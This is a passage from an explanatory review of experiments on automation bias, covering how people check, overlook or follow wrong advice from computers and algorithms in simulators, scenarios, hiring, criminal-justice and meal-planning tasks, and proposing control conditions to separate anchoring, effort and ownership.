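On average, the students did not prefer the computer, and they mostly followed whichever source was more reliable. Skitka concludes that people make commission errors because they act before seeking other information. The airliner result is striking because she modelled the scenario on the 1992 simulator flights in which most pilots with an automated checklist shut down the wrong engine. Those pilots had to find the contrary readings among their instruments, whereas the students were told them directly.

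An average of zero could also arise if half the students always followed the computer and half always followed the gauges. The airliner scores did cluster around −0.33 and +0.33, and Skitka suggests that some people systematically prefer one source. But the clusters probably reflect how people break ties. The two sources were equally reliable in six of the 18 choices. A student who always followed the more reliable source, and chose the computer whenever there was a tie, would score 6 ÷ 18 = 0.33 without ever rejecting the better evidence. A student who chose the gauges in ties would likewise score −0.33.

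Personality only weakly predicted who followed the computer. In each scenario, one trait had a statistically significant correlation of about .26, but it was a different trait each time (closed-mindedness, intolerance of ambiguity and a preference for order). Skitka tested many traits, so some of these correlations may be due to chance.

The scenarios are a fairly weak test of discounting. Someone who reads that one source is right 80% of the time and another 90% can pick the higher number. If pilots discount their gauges because they overrate the computer, stating the computer's reliability removes the cause of the error. The students also had no time pressure, and the text explained what the gauges showed, so they did not have to interpret a needle. The scenarios therefore show that people don't favour a computer they know to be no more reliable than the alternative, but not that people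 never discount evidence.

The result still bears on Skitka's simulator. Students there knew the gauges were always accurate, so one who had read a gauge faced an easier choice than anyone in the scenarios. It therefore seems likely that most students who followed a wrong directive had not taken in the gauge reading.

### A preference for doing something

In the car and reactor scenarios, only one source called for action, the computer for some students and the gauges for others. Students followed the reactor's computer on 68% of choices when it recommended an emergency shutdown, but on only 31% when the gauges pointed to a shutdown and the computer reported no problem. They therefore chose to shut down about equally often in both cases, which shows a clear preference for shutting down but practically none between computer and gauges.

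In the car scenario, students leaned towards whichever source implied that they should stop in eight of the nine combinations of reliability. In the ninth, where the computer was right only half the time and the gauges 90% of the time, they followed the gauges whether or not that meant stopping. The preference for stopping appeared when the car was in a safe neighbourhood and disappeared when stopping meant getting out in a dangerous one. In the reactor scenario, the preference for shutting down was stronger when a missed fault could release radioactivity.

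A preference for action may help explain the commission errors in Skitka's simulator, where students lost nothing by pressing a button. But it cannot explain what happened in the 1992 flights, because the checklist and the instruments both indicated shutting down an engine and differed only on which one.

Skitka calls the preference an action bias, but some of it is sensible caution. Suppose the reactor's computer is right 80% of the time and indicates overheating, while the gauges are right 90% of the time and show nothing wrong. If overheating was as likely as not beforehand and the two sources err independently, the probability of overheating is 31%. A shutdown would cut off electricity to thousands of people for hours, but a 31% chance of releasing radioactivity surely justifies it. A student could therefore follow the less reliable source and shut the reactor down without misjudging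 the evidence.

According to Günzler and Manzey, people who check alarms against raw data seem to accept a little uncertainty when they comply with an alarm, but not when they contradict it. An operator who has checked some of the readings and found nothing wrong may therefore still act on a false alarm.

### Recording what people open

The written scenarios did not require people to search for evidence, the step at which Skitka thinks they fail. Manzey's group in Berlin had students search for it in the simulated life-support system that the group also used to test sleep-deprived students. The computer recorded how many of the readings needed to verify a diagnosis each student opened before accepting it. In each experiment, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis after several correct ones.

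| What the experiment varied | Followed the wrong diagnosis | What those students had opened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Experience of wrong diagnoses in training | 21% | Generally too little |
| Experience of missed alarms in training | 75% | Generally too little |
| Day or night session | 8 of 32 (25%) | By day, an average of 61.5% of the necessary readings |
| How much of the work the aid did | 18 of 42 (43%) | Seven too little, 11 everything necessary |
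| Length of use and an earlier wrong diagnosis | 11 of 88 (12.5%) | Six too little, five everything necessary |

How often people follow a wrong diagnosis varies too much to give as a single figure, even in one laboratory with one task.

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, describe the last two experiments in the table. In the one that varied how much work the aid did, they trained 56 engineering students. Fourteen diagnosed every fault themselves, and the other 42 each used one of three aids. The simplest aid gave only a diagnosis, another also listed the necessary actions, and the third carried out those actions once the student confirmed the diagnosis. After 18 correct diagnoses, each aid gave a wrong one.

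The three aids misled similar numbers of students (six, seven and five out of 14). In the unaided group, 13 of the 14 students diagnosed the same fault correctly, so the readings were clear enough for trained students to identify it.

The students skipped more when checking took more work. They opened 98% of the necessary readings when two were enough to verify a diagnosis, and 93% when they needed three or four. Some faults also required them to adjust the system and see how it responded, and for these they completed only 91% of the necessary steps. Those with the most automated aid tended to leave out the adjustment. The effort account predicts this decline, though it is small. Students also gradually stopped opening readings that were useful but not essential, which was a harmless way to save effort.

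This fairly thorough checking did not protect them. Students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened about the same share of the necessary readings as those who caught it, and 11 of the 18 had opened all of them. In the day-and-night experiment, by contrast, the seven students who erred by day were already opening fewer readings than those who caught the mistake (75.5% against 94.9% on average) and had gradually been checking less. They had seen 36 correct diagnoses over two sessions, twice as many as the students with the three aids, which gave them more time to become careless. But each experiment had so few errors that the difference between the two results could also be chance.

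#### What failures teach

Experiencing an aid's failures can make people check more, but perhaps only for the kind of failure they experienced. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 people on the simulation. Some experienced the aid failing to raise an alarm, while others only heard that failures might occur. The first group monitored the system better and made fewer omission errors, but they checked the aid's diagnoses no more than the others did and were no less likely to follow a wrong one.

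People who have seen an aid give a wrong diagnosis are less likely to follow a later wrong one. In the 88-student experiment, half the students saw the aid make a mistake at the beginning of the session. When it made another at the end, two of these 44 students followed it, compared with nine of the 44 who had never seen it fail.

Among the students who worked with the aid for longest, those who had seen the early mistake also trusted the aid less at first. Their trust slowly recovered as the aid gave 20 correct diagnoses, but their checking did not decline. They opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92% among students who had not seen the mistake. This is hard to explain if people check less simply because they trust more. It also suggests that a habit of checking can outlast the distrust that started it, at least for two hours.

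The number of correct diagnoses students saw before the final, wrong one did not reliably affect whether they followed it. Six of the 44 students who had seen five correct diagnoses followed the wrong one, as did five of the 44 who had seen 20. Learned carelessness should have made the second group more likely to follow it, though a single session may be too short for carelessness to develop.

### Opening a reading without taking it in

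The 11 students who opened everything and still followed the wrong diagnosis could have overruled the readings or failed to take them in. To find out which, Manzey and colleagues compared how long students spent on each reading. Students who caught the mistake spent much longer on each reading when the readings did not fit the diagnosis, but those who followed the wrong diagnosis spent no longer than they had when the aid was right. The researchers infer that these students never noticed the contradiction, because noticing it would have slowed them down.

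The inference is reasonable but uncertain. The comparison includes all 18 students who erred, and seven of them had not opened necessary readings, so they may never have seen the contradiction. It doesn't show how the other 11 behaved. A student who saw an odd value and quickly dismissed it wouldn't have slowed down either.

The 88-student experiment, reported in *Misuse of automation*, was a more direct test. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey stopped the simulation as soon as a student had accepted or rejected the final diagnosis. They then asked the students what the aid had proposed, which readings they had opened and how the critical readings compared with each other.

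Six of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had not opened enough readings to check it. Of the five who had, four could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of these four said the nitrogen flow was at its standard level, when it was much lower. The other could not recall how two readings compared, although he had opened both, according to the log. The fifth student knew about all the contrary evidence but followed the aid anyway, and he could not clearly explain why. Among the 77 students who rejected the wrong diagnosis, only four could not recall all the necessary readings.

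This is the best evidence that people sometimes look at contrary evidence without taking it in, and it suggests that discounting was rare in this task. But the sample included only five students who opened everything and still erred. If one of the five was discounting the evidence, the 95% interval for the true share who discount it is about 1% to 72%.

The comparison with the other 77 students also makes the test look more informative than it is. Those students had rejected the diagnosis, presumably because they had noticed a reading that contradicted it, so it isn't surprising that they remembered the reading. A better comparison would be with how well students recall readings when the aid is right. If they often forget ordinary readings too, poor recall may be weak evidence of why the four went wrong.

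#### Remembering evidence that was not there

Memory may also change to fit a decision. In their 1998 study of airline pilots, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that some pilots who shut down an engine after a false fire message remembered other signs of fire that would have been good reasons for the shutdown but had not been present. Since there were no such signs to misread, the pilots seem to have filled in what usually accompanies a fire.

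The three students who reported a standard nitrogen flow made a similar mistake, reporting what they would have seen if the aid's diagnosis had been correct. They may have glanced at the display and seen what they expected, or they may have registered the low flow, accepted the diagnosis anyway, and then remembered a flow that fitted their decision. The questions came immediately afterwards, so there was little time for memory to change, but the students had already made their decision. Stopping the simulation to ask the questions after the last reading but before the decision would be a cleaner test.

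False memories also make it harder for people to learn from mistakes. A pilot who remembers several signs of fire will think the shutdown was justified and see no reason to check more carefully next time. Investigators who rely on interviews may also wrongly conclude that the pilot checked.

#### Eyes in the right place

Other experiments, which don't involve an aid's diagnosis, support the idea that people can look at information without taking it in. In 1997 Duley, Westerman, Molloy and Parasuraman laid the display that people had to monitor for automation failures over the display for their manual task. People doing the manual task were then already looking in the right place, but they still missed failures. In a simulator study by Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007), which Manzey and colleagues cite, pilots looked at the indicator showing their flight management system's mode but still made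 errors about the mode.

Both findings are consistent with some experiments in which controllers missed aircraft conflicts with no detectable change in where they looked. But people also miss things in plain sight without automation, so the findings do not show that trusting the automation made people inattentive.

A log of clicks is even less informative than eye tracking. Students in the Berlin simulation could open a reading without looking at it, so the number of readings they opened is an upper limit on the number they saw. Because the researchers had trained them to check the aid, some may have learned to click through the readings as a routine. At work, where people haven't just been trained to check, more of them would probably skip the readings altogether. Similarly, a record that someone opened the documents behind an AI model's summary shows that they had the chance to find a mistake,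 but not that they looked for one.

### Wrong advice and missing advice

Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, had people repeatedly use an aid that worked correctly, then compared what happened when it suddenly gave wrong advice or none at all. Wrong advice reduced the accuracy of people's diagnoses much more. If people erred only because they paid too little attention to the raw data, the two failures should have caused about equal trouble. Wrong advice therefore seems to do harm of its own, beyond leaving people out of practice or less aware of what the system is doing.

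However, missing advice is also easier to cope with than wrong advice, because people who expect a diagnosis and don't get one know they have to work it out themselves. People given a wrong diagnosis have no such warning. The comparison cannot show whether they skipped the contrary evidence, missed it or overruled it.

### Evidence that nobody has to look for

People sometimes receive contrary evidence without searching for it. Sarter and Schroeder (2001) tested pilots in simulated icing that could affect either the wings or the tailplane. One aid told the pilots which kind of icing they had, and another also recommended a response. When the aids were wrong, pilots did worse than those without an aid, especially if the aid recommended a response. Manzey and colleagues attribute this mainly to pilots following the advice even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it.

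These pilots did not have to open a display to feel how the aircraft was moving, so failing to search cannot explain their errors. They may have been too busy to notice what they felt, or they may have noticed it and trusted the aid more. The second possibility seems more plausible here than in the life-support simulation, where students could compare a flow reading with a known standard. A pilot has to judge, under time pressure, a movement that is rare in normal flying. It may be reasonable to give an uncertain sensation less weight than an aid that is usually right. Skitka's scenarios and the Berlin simulation both presented evidence that was easy to interpret, so their results may underestimate how often people discount evidence that is harder to interpret.

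## Experiments that change the adviser or the timing of advice

Pilots in simulated icing may have followed a faulty aid despite the feel of the aircraft because they thought it was more reliable than their own judgment, or because they received its advice before they had made up their minds. Experimenters can test the first explanation by giving everyone the same advice but telling some people that it came from a computer and others that it came from a person. They can test the second by showing the advice only after people have given their own answer.

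### The same advice under two labels

Dijkstra, Liebrand and Timminga (1998), in *Persuasiveness of expert systems*, studied how 84 people judged advice from expert systems, which are programs that reason from rules written by specialists. Participants thought the expert system was more objective and rational than a human adviser when both gave the same arguments. They also thought a problem was easier when the advice supposedly came from an expert system and took the form of if-then rules.

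Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, measured how much difference such beliefs make to what people do. Participants made an estimate, saw some advice and then made a final estimate. The weight on advice is the share of the distance to the advice that a person moves:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Someone who guesses that a man weighs 143 pounds, reads an estimate of 163 and settles on 153 has given the advice a weight of 50%.

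| Task | People | Weight on advice "from people" | Weight on advice "from an algorithm" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guess a man's weight from a photograph | 202 | 30% | 45% |
| Forecast the chart positions of songs | 215 | 21% | 37% |
| Predict how much a stranger would like a possible date | 286 | 26% | 38% |
| Guess the man's weight (university sample) | 102 | 35% | 50% |

People gave the same advice 12 to 16 percentage points more weight when they thought an algorithm had produced it. The effect was about 0.4 standard deviations in the weight-estimation and dating tasks. Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers to predict the dating result. On average, the researchers expected people to give the human advice 14 points more weight.

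Only the label differed, so this is good evidence that beliefs about machines affect reliance. But people gave advice labelled as human 57% to 70% as much weight as the same advice labelled as algorithmic, so most of the advice's influence did not depend on thinking it came from a machine.

The extra reliance made people more accurate, because the advice about the man's weight was 163 pounds and he weighed 164. In another experiment, with 671 people, the researchers described the human adviser as one randomly chosen participant and the algorithm as drawing on the estimates of 314 participants. People should have given the human's advice a weight of about 50% and the algorithm's a weight of 100%, but the actual weights were 24% and 34%. So people can believe that a machine judges better than a person and still give its advice much too little weight, as in the coloured-dot experiments.

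The belief account is also not the only one that can explain the label effect. Logg and colleagues found that people were clearly more confident in the algorithm than in the human adviser, and people who expect fewer errors also have less reason to spend effort on checking. The results do count against any explanation in which the source of the advice makes no difference.

### Advice that is wrong

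The evidence that a machine adviser has a distinct effect is weaker for bad advice, which is the kind automation bias concerns. Dijkstra (1999), in *User agreement with incorrect expert system advice*, gave 71 people incorrect advice from an expert system. Compared with the 35 who disagreed at least once, the 36 who always agreed reported less mental effort, found the cases easier and remembered less about them.

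Dijkstra concludes that the participants who always agreed with the advice hardly studied it and just trusted the system. Their low recall suggests that they hadn't examined the advice closely, but people trying to save effort would show the same pattern without any special trust in machines. The participants' own behaviour also determined which group they were in, so those who always agreed may have been less interested in the task.

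Two political scientists, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, showed people in the Netherlands a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. They told some people that an algorithm had made the prediction and others that a human expert had. People did not follow the algorithm more than the expert. The researchers found the same in a second study and in a third with civil servants.

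The second study also varied the teacher's ethnic background. People were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence, meaning that people adopt advice that matches what they already believe about a group. It did not appear among the civil servants, whom the researchers surveyed shortly after a scandal over a discriminatory algorithm used by the Dutch authorities.

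*Michael is better than Mehmet* (Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, 2024) tested for selective adherence in hiring. In the study, 260 German speakers reviewed job applicants whom a simulated algorithm had scored from 0 to 100%. For half the participants, the algorithm gave Turkish applicants scores 10 points lower than equally qualified German ones and never put them in the final selection. Participants could change the scores.

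Participants with the biased algorithm made corrections about 25% larger in total, but the bias explained less than 2% of the variation between people. Only 41% of them said afterwards that the algorithm had favoured Germans, compared with 12% of those whose algorithm had not.

The evidence that prejudiced participants corrected less is thin. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach correlated three measures of attitudes towards Turkish people with the size of the corrections in each of two hiring rounds. One of the six correlations (−.156) was statistically significant. If the six tests were independent, at least one correlation that strong would occur by chance about 7% of the time. The analysis also appears to include the 130 people whose algorithm was fair, and it counted every correction to any applicant, including those that hurt Turkish applicants. The experiment had no human adviser, so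 it cannot show whether people would have accepted the same scores from a colleague.

Other studies make selective adherence more plausible. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *‘Just like I thought’*, found that police officers trusted and followed an AI's recommendations when these matched their own professional intuition, and that explanations did not affect their trust. In an experiment by Green and Chen, people followed an algorithm more often when it predicted that a black defendant would reoffend or that a white defendant would not.

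A general belief that computers are superior does not easily explain these results, since people who hold it should also follow a computer's unexpected advice. Confirmation bias fits the results better. If so, prejudice could be mistaken for automation bias in the records of a hiring office or a court, because either one would appear there as a person approving a bad recommendation.

### Why the label experiments disagree

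Logg and colleagues mostly compared the algorithm with ordinary people, while Alon-Barkat and Busuioc compared it with an expert. This probably explains much of the disagreement, since Rieger's participants ranked an AI between a human expert and a novice. In a 2006 study by Promberger and Baron, people who imagined being patients followed a doctor's recommendation of an operation more often than a computer's. Logg and colleagues object that such comparisons confuse the kind of adviser with the adviser's quality, because nobody knows how much weight a doctor's advice deserves. Pilots and radiologists, though, usually have to choose between a machine and their own expert judgement.

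People's preference for human or automated advice also depends on the question. In several studies, people preferred their friends' recommendations of books, films and jokes to an algorithm's. Yet Logg and colleagues found that people preferred the algorithm even when predicting romantic attraction. One difference is that their participants had to predict what a stranger would like, while a film recommendation concerns one's own taste, which friends may know well. People also expect machines to overlook what is distinctive about a case. Longoni and others found that people rated computerised doctors as less able than human ones to recognise what was unique about their condition.

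Professional experience reduced the effect in one of Logg's experiments. She and her colleagues recruited 70 people who worked in US national security and 301 members of the public, who made three forecasts and the estimate of the man's weight. The public gave more weight to advice from an algorithm. The professionals gave little weight to either adviser, and were less accurate than the public when the advice carried the algorithm label. (The advice was not always good. It gave a 12% chance to sanctions over a cyber attack, which a government imposed two days before the deadline.)

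But some professionals do use advice. Rosbach and colleagues cite a study in which general practitioners assessing patients' cancer risk gave an AI's advice a weight of about 54%, more than most of Logg's lay participants gave. Experts who forecast world events get little quick feedback that might show them the value of a second opinion, and perhaps doctors are more used to having test results override their impressions.

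Finally, seeing an adviser fail can change how much people rely on it. In experiments by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey in 2015, people who had seen an algorithm make errors became less likely to choose its forecasts, even though it was still better than the human alternative. Logg and colleagues point out that participants who had seen no errors either preferred the algorithm or were indifferent, although other researchers often cite this work as evidence that people dislike algorithms. The effect of errors is also uncertain, since Logg and colleagues report that Dijkstra's participants still preferred the expert system after seeing it err. If an aid rarely fails, or nobody discovers its failures, people keep any preference for it that its label created.

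Another of Logg's experiments helps in interpreting studies of timing. The 403 participants had to rank a US state by its number of airline passengers, and chose in advance whose estimate would determine their bonus. When choosing between an algorithm and another participant, 88% chose the algorithm, compared with 66% when the alternative was their own estimate. They had not yet seen any information about the state and had no earlier answer to defend, so people evidently favour their own judgement just because it is theirs.

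### Answering before the advice arrives

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forms of cognitive forcing, designs that interrupt quick acceptance of advice. They recruited 199 people online and showed them photographs of meals. Participants had to pick out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it recognised and suggested four replacements, with the carbohydrate saving and flavour similarity of each.

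In the ordinary designs, the AI's suggestions and explanations appeared immediately, sometimes with a statement of its confidence. In the forcing designs, participants had to click a button to see the AI's advice, make their own choice first, or wait 30 seconds while the screen showed the message "AI is processing the image". Another group worked without AI.

Together, the three forcing designs significantly reduced reliance on wrong suggestions compared with the ordinary designs, but participants still accepted some wrong suggestions on meals where they would have done better alone.

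The designs that reduced over-reliance most were also the ones participants liked least, found hardest and trusted least. Buçinca and colleagues see this as a drawback of making people think. The result is also consistent with the belief account, because a slow or demanding system may seem less competent, and people will follow it less if it does.

On average, forcing helped people more if they had a high need for cognition, meaning that they enjoy effortful thinking. This makes sense if a delay or a button only provides an opportunity to think, since someone who dislikes effortful thinking can just wait out the 30 seconds. The designs may therefore be least helpful to the people who need them most, although need for cognition had inconsistent effects in the maze and chatbot experiments.

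### Verdicts before and after the AI's

In many public offices, a computer gives its assessment first and an official then confirms or changes it. Catalan prisons use such a system, RisCanvi, to estimate inmates' risk of reoffending. Officials disagree with it 3.2% of the time, and 18% of the inmates it classifies as high-risk reoffend. Together these figures are weaker evidence of over-reliance than they may seem, because the first covers all inmates and the second only those rated high-risk. But under this procedure, officials never have to give a judgement of their own.

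In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) imitated this procedure with 150 people in Spain. Each participant read three criminal cases with seven witness statements that pointed towards guilt or innocence, and rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. A fictitious AI agreed with the witnesses in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third.

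One group saw the AI's assessment first, confirmed or changed it, and then gave a final judgement with the assessment no longer on screen. The other group gave its own judgement first and then saw the assessment, which it could confirm or change. The table shows how many people agreed with the witnesses in the third case.

| Group | Own judgement, AI's assessment off screen | Verdict with the AI's assessment on screen |
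| --- | --- | --- |
| AI first | 36.8% | 34.2% |
| Own judgement first | 66.2% | 43.2% |

People who had not yet seen the wrong assessment did far better than people who had. When the AI was right, 63.2% of those who had already seen its assessments judged both cases correctly, compared with 35.1% of those who had not. So seeing the AI's answer changed people's judgements by about the same amount whether the answer was right or wrong.

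The protection mostly disappeared once the second group saw the AI's answer. The group's accuracy fell from 66.2% to 43.2%, so at least 17 of the 49 people who had judged the case correctly abandoned their answer. The remaining nine-point gap between the groups, 43.2% against 34.2%, was not statistically significant. It may still be real, because an experiment of this size would often miss such a difference.

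Only 10 people in the group that judged first, and 15 in the other, adopted the wrong assessment outright. The others who gave a wrong verdict, 32 and 35 people respectively, chose "medium". Agudo and colleagues count this as inaccurate because the witnesses pointed clearly one way. But it is quite a reasonable answer for someone who is right about two times in three and learns that an adviser of similar accuracy disagrees. Participants did not know how accurate the AI was, and had just seen it agree with the witnesses twice.

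In a second experiment, 260 people judged nine cases with clearer testimony, rating the defendant's guilt from 0 to 100. When the witnesses indicated innocence and the AI wrongly indicated guilt, the average rating was 18 among people who had not seen the AI's assessment and 28 among those who had. This confirms that seeing the AI's answer influences people's later judgements, even in easy cases, but it doesn't show by itself that making a first judgement protects the final one from that influence.

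Green and Chen obtained a more favourable result when they asked people to estimate the probability that defendants would miss their court date or be arrested before trial. According to Agudo and colleagues, participants were most accurate when they made their own estimate, saw the algorithm's, and then revised their own. They did better than people who saw the algorithm's estimate first and people who never saw it.

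Recent work suggests that answering before seeing automated advice offers only limited protection against over-reliance. The pathologists whom an AI led to abandon correct estimates of tumour cells had already judged the images unaided, but they had done so two weeks earlier, and because of that gap their study does not properly test deciding first. In another experiment, researchers set a language model to give confident wrong answers. Participants switched from the correct answer to the model's after reading its response, and deliberation did not seem to make them more resistant.

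Research on language models also suggests that the effect of a machine label is hard to isolate. Schneiders, Seabrooke and colleagues (2025), in *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers*, found that members of the public were more willing to act on legal advice written by a model than by a lawyer when nobody told them which was which, so something in the text must have persuaded them. However, when asked to tell the two apart, people did better than chance, so some participants may have guessed the source without a label. Comparing real advice from a chatbot with real advice from a person therefore changes the writing as well as the adviser.

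### Three changes at once

As in the pump example, people who answer before seeing the advice have nothing to anchor on, and they have already done most of the work the advice could save them. They also have an answer of their own, which they may feel responsible for and want to defend. So if they follow wrong advice less often, the over-reliance seen when advice comes first could be due to anchoring, effort saving or a reduced sense of responsibility.

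Logg's airline experiment suggests that ownership could matter a great deal. The share of people choosing the algorithm fell by 22 points when the alternative was their own estimate, even though they had not made one yet. If ownership explains why deciding before seeing the advice works, people who cling to their own answers will reject good advice as well as bad. They would still look less biased in any experiment that counted only how often people followed wrong advice.

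Deciding first can also reveal a disagreement with the advice, an effect that none of the three explanations includes. A person who has answered "innocent" and then reads "guilty" knows that at least one of the answers is wrong. Buçinca and colleagues expected curiosity about such a disagreement to lead people to study the AI's explanation. A person who reads "guilty" first gets no such warning unless they go on to form their own view.

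Different control conditions would remove one ingredient at a time:

| What people do | Advice hidden at first | Must work on the question | Has an answer to defend |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| See the advice immediately | No | No | No |
| Wait, then see the advice | Yes | No | No |
| Answer an unrelated question, then see the advice | Yes | No | No |
| See the advice, then write out the evidence before deciding | No | Yes | No |
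| Work out an answer without recording it, then see the advice | Yes | Yes | Weakly |
| Record an answer, then see the advice | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The forced wait comes closest to isolating the effect of the anchor. If it reduced errors as much as recording an answer does, then neither compulsory effort nor ownership would be necessary for that reduction. Buçinca and colleagues included a forced wait, and an earlier study they cite found that delaying an algorithm's advice was enough to improve people's accuracy. But their main result pools the wait with the other two forcing designs, so it does not show how much of the benefit came from the wait. With 199 people and six conditions, the experiment was also better suited to comparing families of designs than to comparing one forcing design with another.

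Some people will use a wait to work out an answer, so it is not a pure control. Asking them to write down what they were thinking about would show how many did. In Rastogi's experiment on predicting students' grades, people who had extra time with the AI's prediction already on screen made almost no better use of the prediction. If a delay before the advice helps and the same delay after it does not, the order matters and not just the time. Comparing studies of meals and students cannot show this, but one experiment could include both delays.

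A control group that first answered an unrelated question would test whether any compulsory answer makes people more alert, or makes them feel that the experimenter expects care. In the meal task, participants could first estimate how many people the dish would serve, which takes time and some thought but produces no answer to compare with the AI's. If this worked as well as a relevant first judgement, the benefit would come from general engagement. Neither Buçinca's six conditions nor Agudo's two groups include this control.

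An experiment could test the effort explanation by requiring people to write down evidence after they see the advice, which leaves the anchor in place. If anchoring works through selective accessibility, people would mostly write down points that support the advice and err as often as before. If they over-rely on advice mainly to save effort, the required work should clearly reduce their errors.

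Ownership is the hardest of the three to isolate, because people who have worked out an answer usually feel that it is theirs. Comparing people who record an answer with people who only reach one comes closest. A stronger version would tell half of those who record an answer that a supervisor will see it beside their final decision. These people would have more at stake in their first answer, so they should hold on to it more firmly, even when the AI is right and they are wrong. Scoring these cases along with those where the AI is wrong and they are right could show whether deciding first makes people better judges of advice or only more stubborn.
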